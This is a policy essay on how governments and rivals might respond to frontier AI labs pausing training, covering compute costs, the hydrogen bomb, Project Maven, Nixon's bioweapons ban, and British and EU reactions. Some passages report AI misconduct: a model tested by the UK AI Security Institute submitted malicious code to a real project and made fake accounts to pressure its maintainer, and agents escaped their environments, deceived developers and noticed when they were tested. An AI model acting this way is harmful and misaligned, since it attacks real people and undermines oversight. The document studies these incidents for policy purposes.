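The lab still has to pay for that capacity. According to The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026), the full 10-gigawatt Ohio campus could cost at least $500 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt including chips. Spread over five years, that is about $460 million for six weeks of 400 megawatts, before interest, so few companies would leave that capacity idle if they had any alternative.

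The lab could use the chips to serve customers, which would bring in money and give the public more access to the current model while the next one is on hold. The lab could then cut prices or raise usage limits, which could put pressure on rivals. A rival that lost customers as a result would have less revenue but more chips free for training.

A lab that postpones a training run could also use the computing power for safety research, some of which needs a lot of it, as does monitoring of the kind OpenAI added in the summer. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work, Rojas reports, and those people will need chips too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the company's other research and development continues during the delay. Much of the capacity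 reserved for a postponed run would probably go to other work in the same lab.

The lab could also sublet the chips to a rival, directly or through a cloud company. If the rival has *C* gigawatts and rents another *c* gigawatts for *p* weeks, it gains at most about

$$p \times \frac{c}{C}$$

weeks of progress, assuming that progress is proportional to compute. A rival with 2 gigawatts that rented all 400 megawatts for six weeks would gain 1.2 weeks. The real gain would likely be smaller, since the rival's researchers wouldn't become any more numerous and moving work to another company's data center takes time. But if the pause and the sublease both lasted a year, the same calculation gives more than ten weeks, which is a lot when the leading labs are only months apart.

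Finally, the lab could give up capacity permanently, by ending a lease or turning down the next phase of a campus. This would help rivals most, because they could make long-term plans to use it. The lab is unlikely to do this in a pause of a few weeks, since it would lose 20 years of capacity to save a month or two of rent.

The lab would make most of these choices itself, within the terms of its lease. In Ohio, OpenAI would control the equipment, while SB Energy would own and operate the data centers, The News International reports. A landlord usually has to approve a sublease. Nvidia would also have an interest, because it guarantees the first 4.25 gigawatts of the project and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). A guarantor would care much more about whether a long pause made OpenAI unable to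 pay than about whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

Federal officials have no obvious way to hand the chips to someone else. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog argues that no existing statute explicitly mentions allocating compute, so officials would have to rely on emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act. A blog comment is weak authority, but it's consistent with Rozenshtein's doubts about how far the act reaches. The government could more plausibly demand priority for its own work on the chips, which wouldn't help a rival lab.

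Biden's order would have required tenants on federal land to plan to offer startups and small firms any computing capacity they weren't using for frontier training or other purposes under the lease. A lab that paused there might have had to offer its idle chips to smaller competitors. Those firms probably couldn't have trained a frontier model on the chips in six weeks, but the lab would have lost some control over who benefited from its pause.

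Congress could go further and regulate how labs use their chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require labs to devote set shares of their compute to outside customers and to safety research, leaving the rest for making models more capable. If the share for customers were 100%, labs would in effect have to pause and leave idle any chips their customers didn't use. Because the rule would apply to every lab, a lab that slowed down wouldn't free chips for a rival to train on.

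### Private money, long waits and local votes

Even at the largest federal site, the government has arranged only a small part of the money. The $33.3 billion for Ohio's gas plants, which comes from Japan, is less than 7% of the campus's likely cost. Private investors are paying for the whole $100 billion project in Kentucky. If officials withdrew support from a lab that investors still believed in, the lab would lose some convenience and perhaps some time, but it would keep most of its funding.

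Officials can't do much for a rival that has money but can't get chips or power. Faster permits don't produce more chips, and an agency that helps one American lab get chips sooner may make another wait. Nvidia, which supplies the chips and guarantees some leases, probably has more influence than the Energy Department over which labs grow.

Federal support also takes years to produce any computing power. The first part of the Ohio campus should open in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. If the government responded to a lab's pause by giving a rival a similar site, the pause would probably end long before the rival could use any computing power from it. Most of the benefit would arrive after Trump leaves office in January 2029. Redirected land and permits are therefore a serious threat only to a lab that stops for years, or one that investors abandon because they expect the government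 to be hostile.

State and local authorities can block projects that Washington supports. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement for Paducah, and SB Energy has asked Ohio for permission to fill streams and wetlands. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local measures in 10 states, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

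These votes limit how much any administration can speed up a favored lab, but they may also make federal favors more valuable. If towns keep rejecting data centers, builders will have fewer private sites and will compete harder for federal land, where local governments may have less power to stop them. Capacity that already has permits would also become more valuable, so a pausing lab that kept its leases would have an asset its rivals couldn't easily replace.

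## What happened when scientists and companies held back before

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so it's too early to know how officials would treat a longer one, or how long they would hold it against a lab. The outcomes of older disputes are known. In 1949 the US government's scientific advisers recommended against building the hydrogen bomb, and in 2018 Google gave up a military AI contract. The government got the work done anyway in both cases. In 1969, though, President Nixon gave up biological weapons, as thousands of scientists had urged.

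### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had promoted the hydrogen bomb since 1942, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, thought the United States should respond by building one. The hydrogen bomb, also called the "Super", would use an atomic bomb to ignite hydrogen fuel and might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

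The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, and all eight members at the meeting agreed. They argued that a bomb with no upper limit on its power would mainly kill civilians and "might become a weapon of genocide". They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years, although nobody could know whether a design worked without building and exploding it. If the Russians built one, they argued, the United States could retaliate with its existing stock of atomic bombs. Six members wanted the United States to give up the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon, and expected to detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

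In the same report, the committee called for more bomb material and more work on small atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also supported research on "boosters", atomic bombs that burn a little hydrogen fuel. Its position was closer to that of a lab canceling one dangerous training run than to that of a lab stopping all work.

Military leaders replied within a month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a much longer rebuttal, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He pointed out that the advisers called the Super uniquely terrible but also said ordinary atomic bombs could answer it. By his figures,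 matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 atomic bombs.

That was a good objection, but McMahon also accused the advisers of exaggerating the technical difficulty "to dampen feelings of urgency", much as David Sacks later looked for hidden motives behind the labs' warnings. McMahon accepted that the weapon was as destructive as the advisers said, and took that as the reason to get it first.

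Truman asked three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb. Meade (2018) writes in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* that Acheson believed the Soviets wouldn't wait and the American public wouldn't tolerate a delay. The three met Truman on January 31, 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him off and signed. General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, recalled that the president had already made up his mind.

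In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), reproduced by the Truman Library, Truman said he had told the AEC to keep working on every kind of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them. He did not mention the advisers or blame anyone for holding back.

### Who built the bomb, and why Livermore followed

Truman's order went to Los Alamos, which was already responsible for the work. The physicist Hans Bethe visited that April and tried to defend the committee's advice. In a 1954 essay, later published as *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982), he recalled meeting "almost universal hostility". The staff were enthusiastic about the work and moving quickly.

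Problems with the design held them up. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original scheme would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and had other serious flaws. In early 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with the idea of using radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the hydrogen fuel. Los Alamos successfully tested a device based on this idea on November 1, 1952. McMahon had predicted success by early 1952, which was only months too early, but he had been relying on a design that didn't work.

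According to Bethe, Oppenheimer's committee immediately accepted the new hydrogen bomb design in 1951 and recommended more money for it than Los Alamos had requested. But Tom Ramos (2020) writes in *The Second Weapons Lab* that the committee still opposed further hydrogen bomb research that October, even as it recommended a test. Bethe's account of the new design seems more likely to be right because, although he sympathized with the committee, he cites sworn testimony from several years later.

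Oppenheimer's committee did continue to oppose a second laboratory. Teller left Los Alamos in the fall of 1951 after disagreements about the test date and who should run the project, and campaigned for a competing laboratory. The committee turned him down in December. The Air Force, which wanted very large bombs for its long-range bombers, was more helpful and tried to set up its own weapons laboratory near Chicago. Ramos reports that the Air Force's chief scientist, David Griggs, helped get Teller a meeting with the defense secretary in March 1952, though Ramos acknowledges that no surviving records support part of his account of Griggs's role. The pressure from the Pentagon is well documented. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a 1952 memorandum, Acting Defense Secretary William Foster asked for a review of the whole effort.

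The AEC gave in that spring, partly because Lawrence already had a site and staff ready. He had obtained an old naval air station at Livermore, California, for a giant machine to produce bomb material. The machine failed, but young Berkeley physicists had already used the site to prepare an experiment for a 1951 bomb test. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, quotes Lawrence's later estimate that the failed project had sped up the laboratory's setup by at least a year. Oppenheimer testified that the available site and staff helped to change his mind.

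The Livermore laboratory opened with 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000 in September 1952, too late to contribute to the first hydrogen bomb. Its director, Herbert York, recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive that nobody from his laboratory was at the test. Bethe wrote that Livermore "could not" have sped up the work at Los Alamos, because Los Alamos had planned the next series of bombs before Livermore existed.

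Bethe was defending his old laboratory, but Livermore's own historians agree that it started badly. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, exploded so weakly that observers called them "fizzles". It began producing successful designs in 1955. By the end of the 1960s, most warheads in the country's strategic stockpile came from Livermore, according to *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), published in the laboratory's Science & Technology Review.

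Did the advice of 1949 cause this? Only partly, I think, is the fairest reading of the record.

By the time the AEC approved Livermore, work on the hydrogen bomb was going well and the advisers had backed the new design. The Army and Navy were also asking Los Alamos for small battlefield weapons, and Ramos describes the laboratory as stretched by competing demands. That would have been a reason for a second laboratory in any case. But the advisers' earlier advice against the bomb gave Oppenheimer and Los Alamos a reputation for reluctance, and people in the Pentagon then interpreted ordinary technical delays as deliberate.

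Los Alamos didn't lose money or staff when the government created a rival laboratory, Livermore. Its theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950 and to more than 50 by 1954. Ramos adds that Livermore had an unwritten obligation not to compete with Los Alamos for people or scarce materials. But Bethe complained that senior scientists at Los Alamos wasted time answering Teller's campaign while they were preparing the first test.

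### What following the advice would have cost

York later studied the dispute in his book *The Advisors* and in an article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He asked what would have happened if Truman had accepted the advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead regardless. He assumed that the United States would have started a crash program after August 1953, when the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from hydrogen fuel. These are his dates for the first true hydrogen bombs:

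| Case | American test | Soviet test | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | Three years |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | Between nine months and a little over three years |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Between two months ahead and five months behind |

In the most probable case, the Soviets would have taken longer because they would have had no American test to learn from. The 1952 test showed them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues about how that design worked. Chinese labs' use of American models raises a similar possibility today, since a leader that holds back could also slow its rivals by giving them less to learn from.

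In the worst case, the United States would have lost its whole three-year lead. York still thought it would have been safe, because it had many more atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design, and because it takes years to go from a first test to a large arsenal. His conclusion that disaster would "almost surely" not have followed is plausible, but he had the benefit of hindsight, while Truman didn't know how far the Soviets had got.

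A pause by a single AI lab now would probably delay the country much less than a pause on the hydrogen bomb would have in 1950. Los Alamos was then the only American laboratory designing nuclear weapons, so no other American lab could have continued the work. By York's dates, waiting from January 1950 until August 1953, about 42 months, would have delayed the American hydrogen bomb by 34 to 41 months.

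### What happened to Oppenheimer

Only Oppenheimer suffered a lasting penalty. The Air Force cut off his access to its secrets after he worked on a study that favored battlefield weapons over hydrogen bombs for the defense of Europe, according to Ramos. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. One of Borden's charges was that Oppenheimer had worked "tirelessly" to slow development of the hydrogen bomb after Truman had approved it.

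Teller testified at the AEC's 1954 hearing that it would be wiser not to grant Oppenheimer a clearance, as Arms Control Wonk (2011) recounts. The AEC revoked his clearance, citing defects in his character, and this ended his role as a government adviser. The AEC gave him its Fermi Award in 1963 but never restored the clearance.

In December 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to strip his security clearance. She found that the commission's political leadership had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy", according to *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022). The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) adds that the process broke the commission's own rules.

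Other members of the committee opposed the bomb just as strongly but suffered far less for it. Rabi, who with Fermi had called it "an evil thing considered in any light", succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. So Oppenheimer's advice alone doesn't explain his punishment. He was far more famous and influential, he had past associations with Communists that his enemies could use, and he kept opposing Air Force plans after losing the first argument.

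Oppenheimer also never had a veto, because the committee only gave advice. In a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the AEC's commissioners told Truman that they could not settle the question themselves either. Officials in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic said they objected to a private company having the final say. Oppenheimer's case suggests that leaving the final say to the president isn't enough to protect someone who remains an effective critic.

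### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google supplied some of the software as a subcontractor. In April 2018 The New York Times reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen people resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told staff that Google wouldn't renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

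A week later Pichai published AI principles. He promised that Google wouldn't design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. He wrote that Google would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

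Other companies took up Maven quickly. The Intercept reported in March 2019, the month Google's contract was due to end, that the defense startup Anduril was working on the project. Business Insider reported that December that Palantir was too. Forbes later found that Amazon and Microsoft had together received Maven work worth about $50 million. Another substitute, the AI company Clarifai, had already been working on Maven alongside Google.

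Here Google's restraint clearly did cause the support for its rivals, but only in the sense that somebody had to do the work Google had left. It's much less clear that officials wanted to reward anyone, because they were filling a gap, as any customer would. The money was also small at first. According to emails reported by The Intercept, Google expected Maven to bring in $15 million initially, about as much revenue as its parent company, Alphabet, took in every hour in 2018.

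The long-run effect was larger. Palantir built the Maven Smart System and won a $480 million contract for it in 2024. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Google executives had hoped to eventually earn as much as $250 million a year. A lab that gives up a small contract may therefore also give up a much larger one later, although Google had no guarantee of winning the contract that Palantir won.

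Officials criticized Google and framed its choice as a matter of competition with China. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. Two days later, Trump tweeted that Google was helping China and its military but not the United States. His public anger ended eleven days after that, on March 27, when he tweeted, after meeting Pichai, that the CEO was "totally committed to the U.S. Military".

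The government didn't blacklist Google. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. By 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models as a replacement for Claude.

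Google was the side that changed its position, and it returned to large defense contracts in less than four years. We can't tell from this history whether the government would have been as forgiving if Google had kept refusing. We also can't conclude that official pressure forced the change, since Google had its own strong commercial reasons to sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

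On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He extended the ban to toxins the following February. The Army had run an offensive program since the Second World War, so the United States was giving up a capability it already had.

Scientists had campaigned against such weapons for years. About 5,000 of them signed a petition delivered to the White House in 1967, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made the case directly to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Other factors also influenced Nixon's decision. The Army's chemical weapons program was in trouble after thousands of sheep died near a test site in Utah in 1968, and Nixon wanted a gesture toward arms control during an unpopular war. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favored ending the germ program, while the Joint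 Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive capability.

Nixon's strategic reasoning was that the country could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it didn't need biological weapons of its own. Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument to Truman, who rejected it in 1950. The argument probably succeeded in 1969 because officials didn't much want the weapon. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. They are also cheap, so American research might have taught poorer countries how to make a weapon that offset the American nuclear advantage.

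No rival laboratory took over the offensive work, and the program's main research center, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, was partly converted to cancer research. But CIA officials secretly kept a small stock of shellfish toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed, as a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed in 1975. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own program, as opponents of unilateral restraint had feared. Yet the United States never resumed its offensive program, even after Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet one in 1992.

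### Which case a lab's pause would resemble

How badly officials wanted the technology explains these outcomes better than how good the scientists' reasons were. That is bad news for a lab that pauses now, because officials' interest in the next frontier model is much closer to their interest in the hydrogen bomb than in germ weapons. Agencies value frontier models for hacking and intelligence work, as the NSA's continued use of Mythos showed.

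The substitutes for a paused lab today look more like those in the Maven case, where Google's replacements were at work within months. Truman's officials, by contrast, took almost three years after the committee's report to open a second laboratory, which needed about three more to produce a good design. A government that lost patience with a paused lab could turn to several capable American companies, though replacing Claude on classified networks still took more than six months.

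A lab that pauses because its agents escape or deceive their developers is warning that the model is dangerous to its owner, which is an important difference from all three cases. Hydrogen bombs and software that labels drone video don't act on their own. Officials in 1950 could believe everything they were told about the bomb's power and still think they would be safer owning it. Germ weapons come closest, because they could spread back to the side that used them, which was one reason officials were willing to give them up. A lab would probably get a better hearing if it showed officials that its model might also harm the side using it, instead of stressing only how powerful the model is.

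## Whether Britain and the European Union would react differently

Britain and the European Union offer a partial test of whether the Trump administration is unusual in seeing a slowdown as lost ground, or whether any government with ambitions in AI would see it that way. Both took up AI safety early and then turned toward growth in 2025, as Washington did. But neither leads the race, so a pause by an American lab would set them back less than it would the United States, and it might even help them.

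### Britain's turn from safety to security

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "catastrophic" harm. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute to test those models.

His successor, Keir Starmer, gave growth more weight. In January 2025 Starmer accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the investor Matt Clifford, who had helped organize the Bletchley summit. Clifford wanted zones where data centers could get permits and power faster, 20 times as much public computing power by 2030, and a government unit to help British AI companies become national champions. He also recommended continued support for the safety institute, so Starmer was mostly adding growth as a goal rather than abandoning safety.

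A month later Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Vance had complained about regulation at the summit, but the British government said it refused because the text was too vague about global governance and didn't do enough on national security. Starmer also wanted good relations with Trump, and it's hard to know which mattered more.

That same week Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and he gave it a new team to work with the interior ministry on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute kept testing frontier models for hacking ability and help with weapons, and studying whether people can control them. In July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for alignment research. Kyle had dropped the subject the Trump administration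 disliked most, but the institute kept nearly all the work that would help officials judge a lab's reasons for pausing.

In 2026 the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of an alignment failure in one of its own tests. During a July test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

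British officials have therefore seen roughly the kind of failure that led OpenAI to stop training in September, so they wouldn't have to rely on a lab's claim that such failures happen.

### How British ministers answered the labs

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, took the warnings of September 2026 more seriously than Trump did, but he didn't endorse a slowdown. He advised other countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, 2026). Days later he asked for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", and said Westminster had too much doomerism (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

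The difference in tone from Washington is clearest in the responses to Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Parliament invited him to give evidence. The Pentagon's Emil Michael attributed the warning to "fear of data centers, fear of change", Constantin reports.

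Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Pentagon officials made a similar complaint about Anthropic, so a British government might also dislike a lab that made a major decision alone. But Burnham wanted governments to make these decisions through international rules, which he planned to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. A lab's pause would support his case for such rules.

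Britain has been slow to regulate frontier AI developers. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but announced no bill on frontier models in the section on his approach to safety. He compared the AI Security Institute to the four factory inspectors Britain appointed in 1833. Earlier factory laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them, whereas Britain now has capable AI inspectors but no law specifically for frontier developers.

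Britain has also officially answered a question about one lab's pause, and that answer is more direct evidence than anything ministers wrote about the September appeal. A Conservative member of Parliament asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to American counterparts about Anthropic's November decision and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. Junior minister Chris Elmore replied on December 3 in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026). He mentioned regular contact with Washington, the institute's good relations with Anthropic and its continued testing of new models, and four guardrails on which Burnham wants international agreement. He didn't answer the question about American powers, and he neither praised nor criticized Anthropic.

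We can't learn much from a careful diplomatic answer like this. But Elmore treated the subject entirely as a matter of safety, when he could have mentioned competition with China or the drawbacks of delay, as Trump and Speaker Johnson did in September.

### What Brussels loosened and what it kept

The EU also turned toward competitiveness at the Paris summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, said that past summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was "focused on action" (von der Leyen, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She offered Europe's public supercomputers to its best start-ups and scientists, and investors set aside €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years, according to Fortune (2025).

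That week the Commission also announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. But the EU's revised law on liability for defective products covers software, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into effect.

In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent plan, which called for up to five "gigafactories", public-private computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Von der Leyen then promised to simplify the EU's digital laws, following a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister (eTrade for all). As part of the resulting Digital Omnibus, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in spring 2026 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such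 as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. They also agreed to postpone the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

But the delay didn't cover the duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Every developer has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and its developer then has four more duties:

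- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its weights from theft and attack

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists loss of control among the risks to assess, and signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A signatory that stopped training because it couldn't control its agents would arguably be keeping that promise, so the Commission would find it hard to object.

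*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused von der Leyen of praising guardrails while helping the industry to deregulate. He has a point about the delayed rules, but they mostly concern particular uses of AI. The EU relaxed its demands on hospitals, employers and their suppliers much more than on frontier labs.

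### How Europeans answered the call to slow down

The Commission's first reply, on September 14, was routine. A spokesperson said the EU favored innovation but that companies had to prove their services were safe, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*.

Two days later, von der Leyen went much further in her annual address to the European Parliament. She cited agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and noted that the chief executives themselves wanted to slow down on self-improving models. Unlike Trump, she took the labs' warning at face value, saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring the main frontier labs together and discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier", in Amodei's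 phrase.

Ursula von der Leyen had very little to lose by backing an AI slowdown, because no leading lab has its headquarters in the EU and few European companies would have to slow down. She set no date for the meeting and named no companies (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament were divided, and skeptics among them pointed out that most leading developers are based elsewhere (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

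National governments with AI companies of their own were less friendly. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place" (quoted in Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Germany's digital ministry called stopping AI development unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments held that halting AI was not an option. But Amodei had proposed slower progress, not a halt, so a government could reject a halt and still accept most of his plan.

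European companies made Lescure's argument too. Mistral accused some incumbents of seeking rules that would favor them over competitors. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs warned that arbitrary thresholds would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, objected to big companies defining what counts as dangerous, choosing their inspectors and then asking for an exemption from competition law. That would be a serious problem if the leading labs formed a cartel, but a lab that pauses alone doesn't need an exemption.

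Like Trump, Lescure and the German ministry judged the proposal mainly by how it would affect their country's place in the race, but the rival they had in mind was American. An official can easily combine this concern about competitiveness with support for pacing. In late August, three weeks before she endorsed pacing, von der Leyen called AI "an economic and technological battle", according to The National (2026).

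### Catching up, losing access or regulating

A pause could look like a chance to catch up. Suppose a European lab is 12 months behind the American leader, and the second American lab is two months behind it. Nobody has measured the European gap reliably, so these numbers are only an illustration:

| Who stops for six months | European lab's distance from the best American model afterwards |
|---|---|
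| The American leader | 10 months |
| Every American lab | 6 months |
| Every American lab and the European one | 12 months |

If one American lab stops, the European lab gains at most two months on the frontier, because the runner-up takes the lead. If all the American labs stop and the European lab doesn't, it gains six months. Lescure's complaint makes sense only if the European lab has to slow down too. If limits applied only to models more capable than any now on sale, a slowdown would be among the best things that could happen to Mistral. Mistral would still have reason to worry about where regulators set the threshold. A European lab that builds on American advances would also gain less than the table suggests.

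Losing access is a bigger concern for most European users, who depend on American models. Washington's export controls on Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed how governments react to that. European independence in AI dominated the G7 summit in Evian and the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, both of which opened days later (Stanciuc, *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, 2026). France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026), and the German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the two countries were considering a joint response (Skai.gr, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026).

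Von der Leyen was more conciliatory, telling the G7 that Europe and the United States needed to be "strong partners in AI" (The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026)). She also wanted European citizens and companies to be able to use the best models safely, according to To Manifesto.

A pause in training wouldn't take any model away from Europeans, so it should cause much less alarm than the June controls did. A lab would cause more alarm if it withheld a finished model from foreigners while Americans used it. Britain might be less worried than its neighbors in that case, because the AI Security Institute tests many models before release and would probably still see this one.

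The European Commission is most likely to treat a pause as a reason to regulate. It already has a law to enforce, and a lab's admission that its safeguards had failed would give it good grounds for asking other developers about theirs. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what Amodei wanted had become law in Europe in August 2025. That is a fair claim about outside scrutiny of models, but the AI Act does not limit the pace of progress.

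European competition law might also hinder a joint slowdown. Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, but Europe "has nobody to ask", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. An American waiver wouldn't protect them from the European Commission, which could investigate the kind of cooperation its president had endorsed.

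### What Europe could redirect, and to whom

Mistral is the obvious candidate for government support because it is the European company most likely to build a frontier model. The French armed forces already have an agreement to use its technology, and other governments could buy from it instead of from a paused American lab. France could not give Mistral a large subsidy on its own, because the European Commission generally has to approve state aid to individual companies.

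The EU could also reserve computing power for European developers. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that the gigafactories would help start-ups train their next models (Heise's *Resilience 2.0*). At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026, she said the plan was for seven sites costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. At $1.20 to the euro and the Ohio campus's rough cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 0.7 gigawatts. This is less than a tenth of what OpenAI has agreed to lease in Ohio, and Mistral would have to share it with other users.

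Britain has less to offer. Its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips, roughly a twentieth of the number in one planned gigafactory. A government unit with up to £500 million supports British AI companies, but the country's strongest lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. If Google paused, British ministers would have to decide whether to treat DeepMind's work in London as British.

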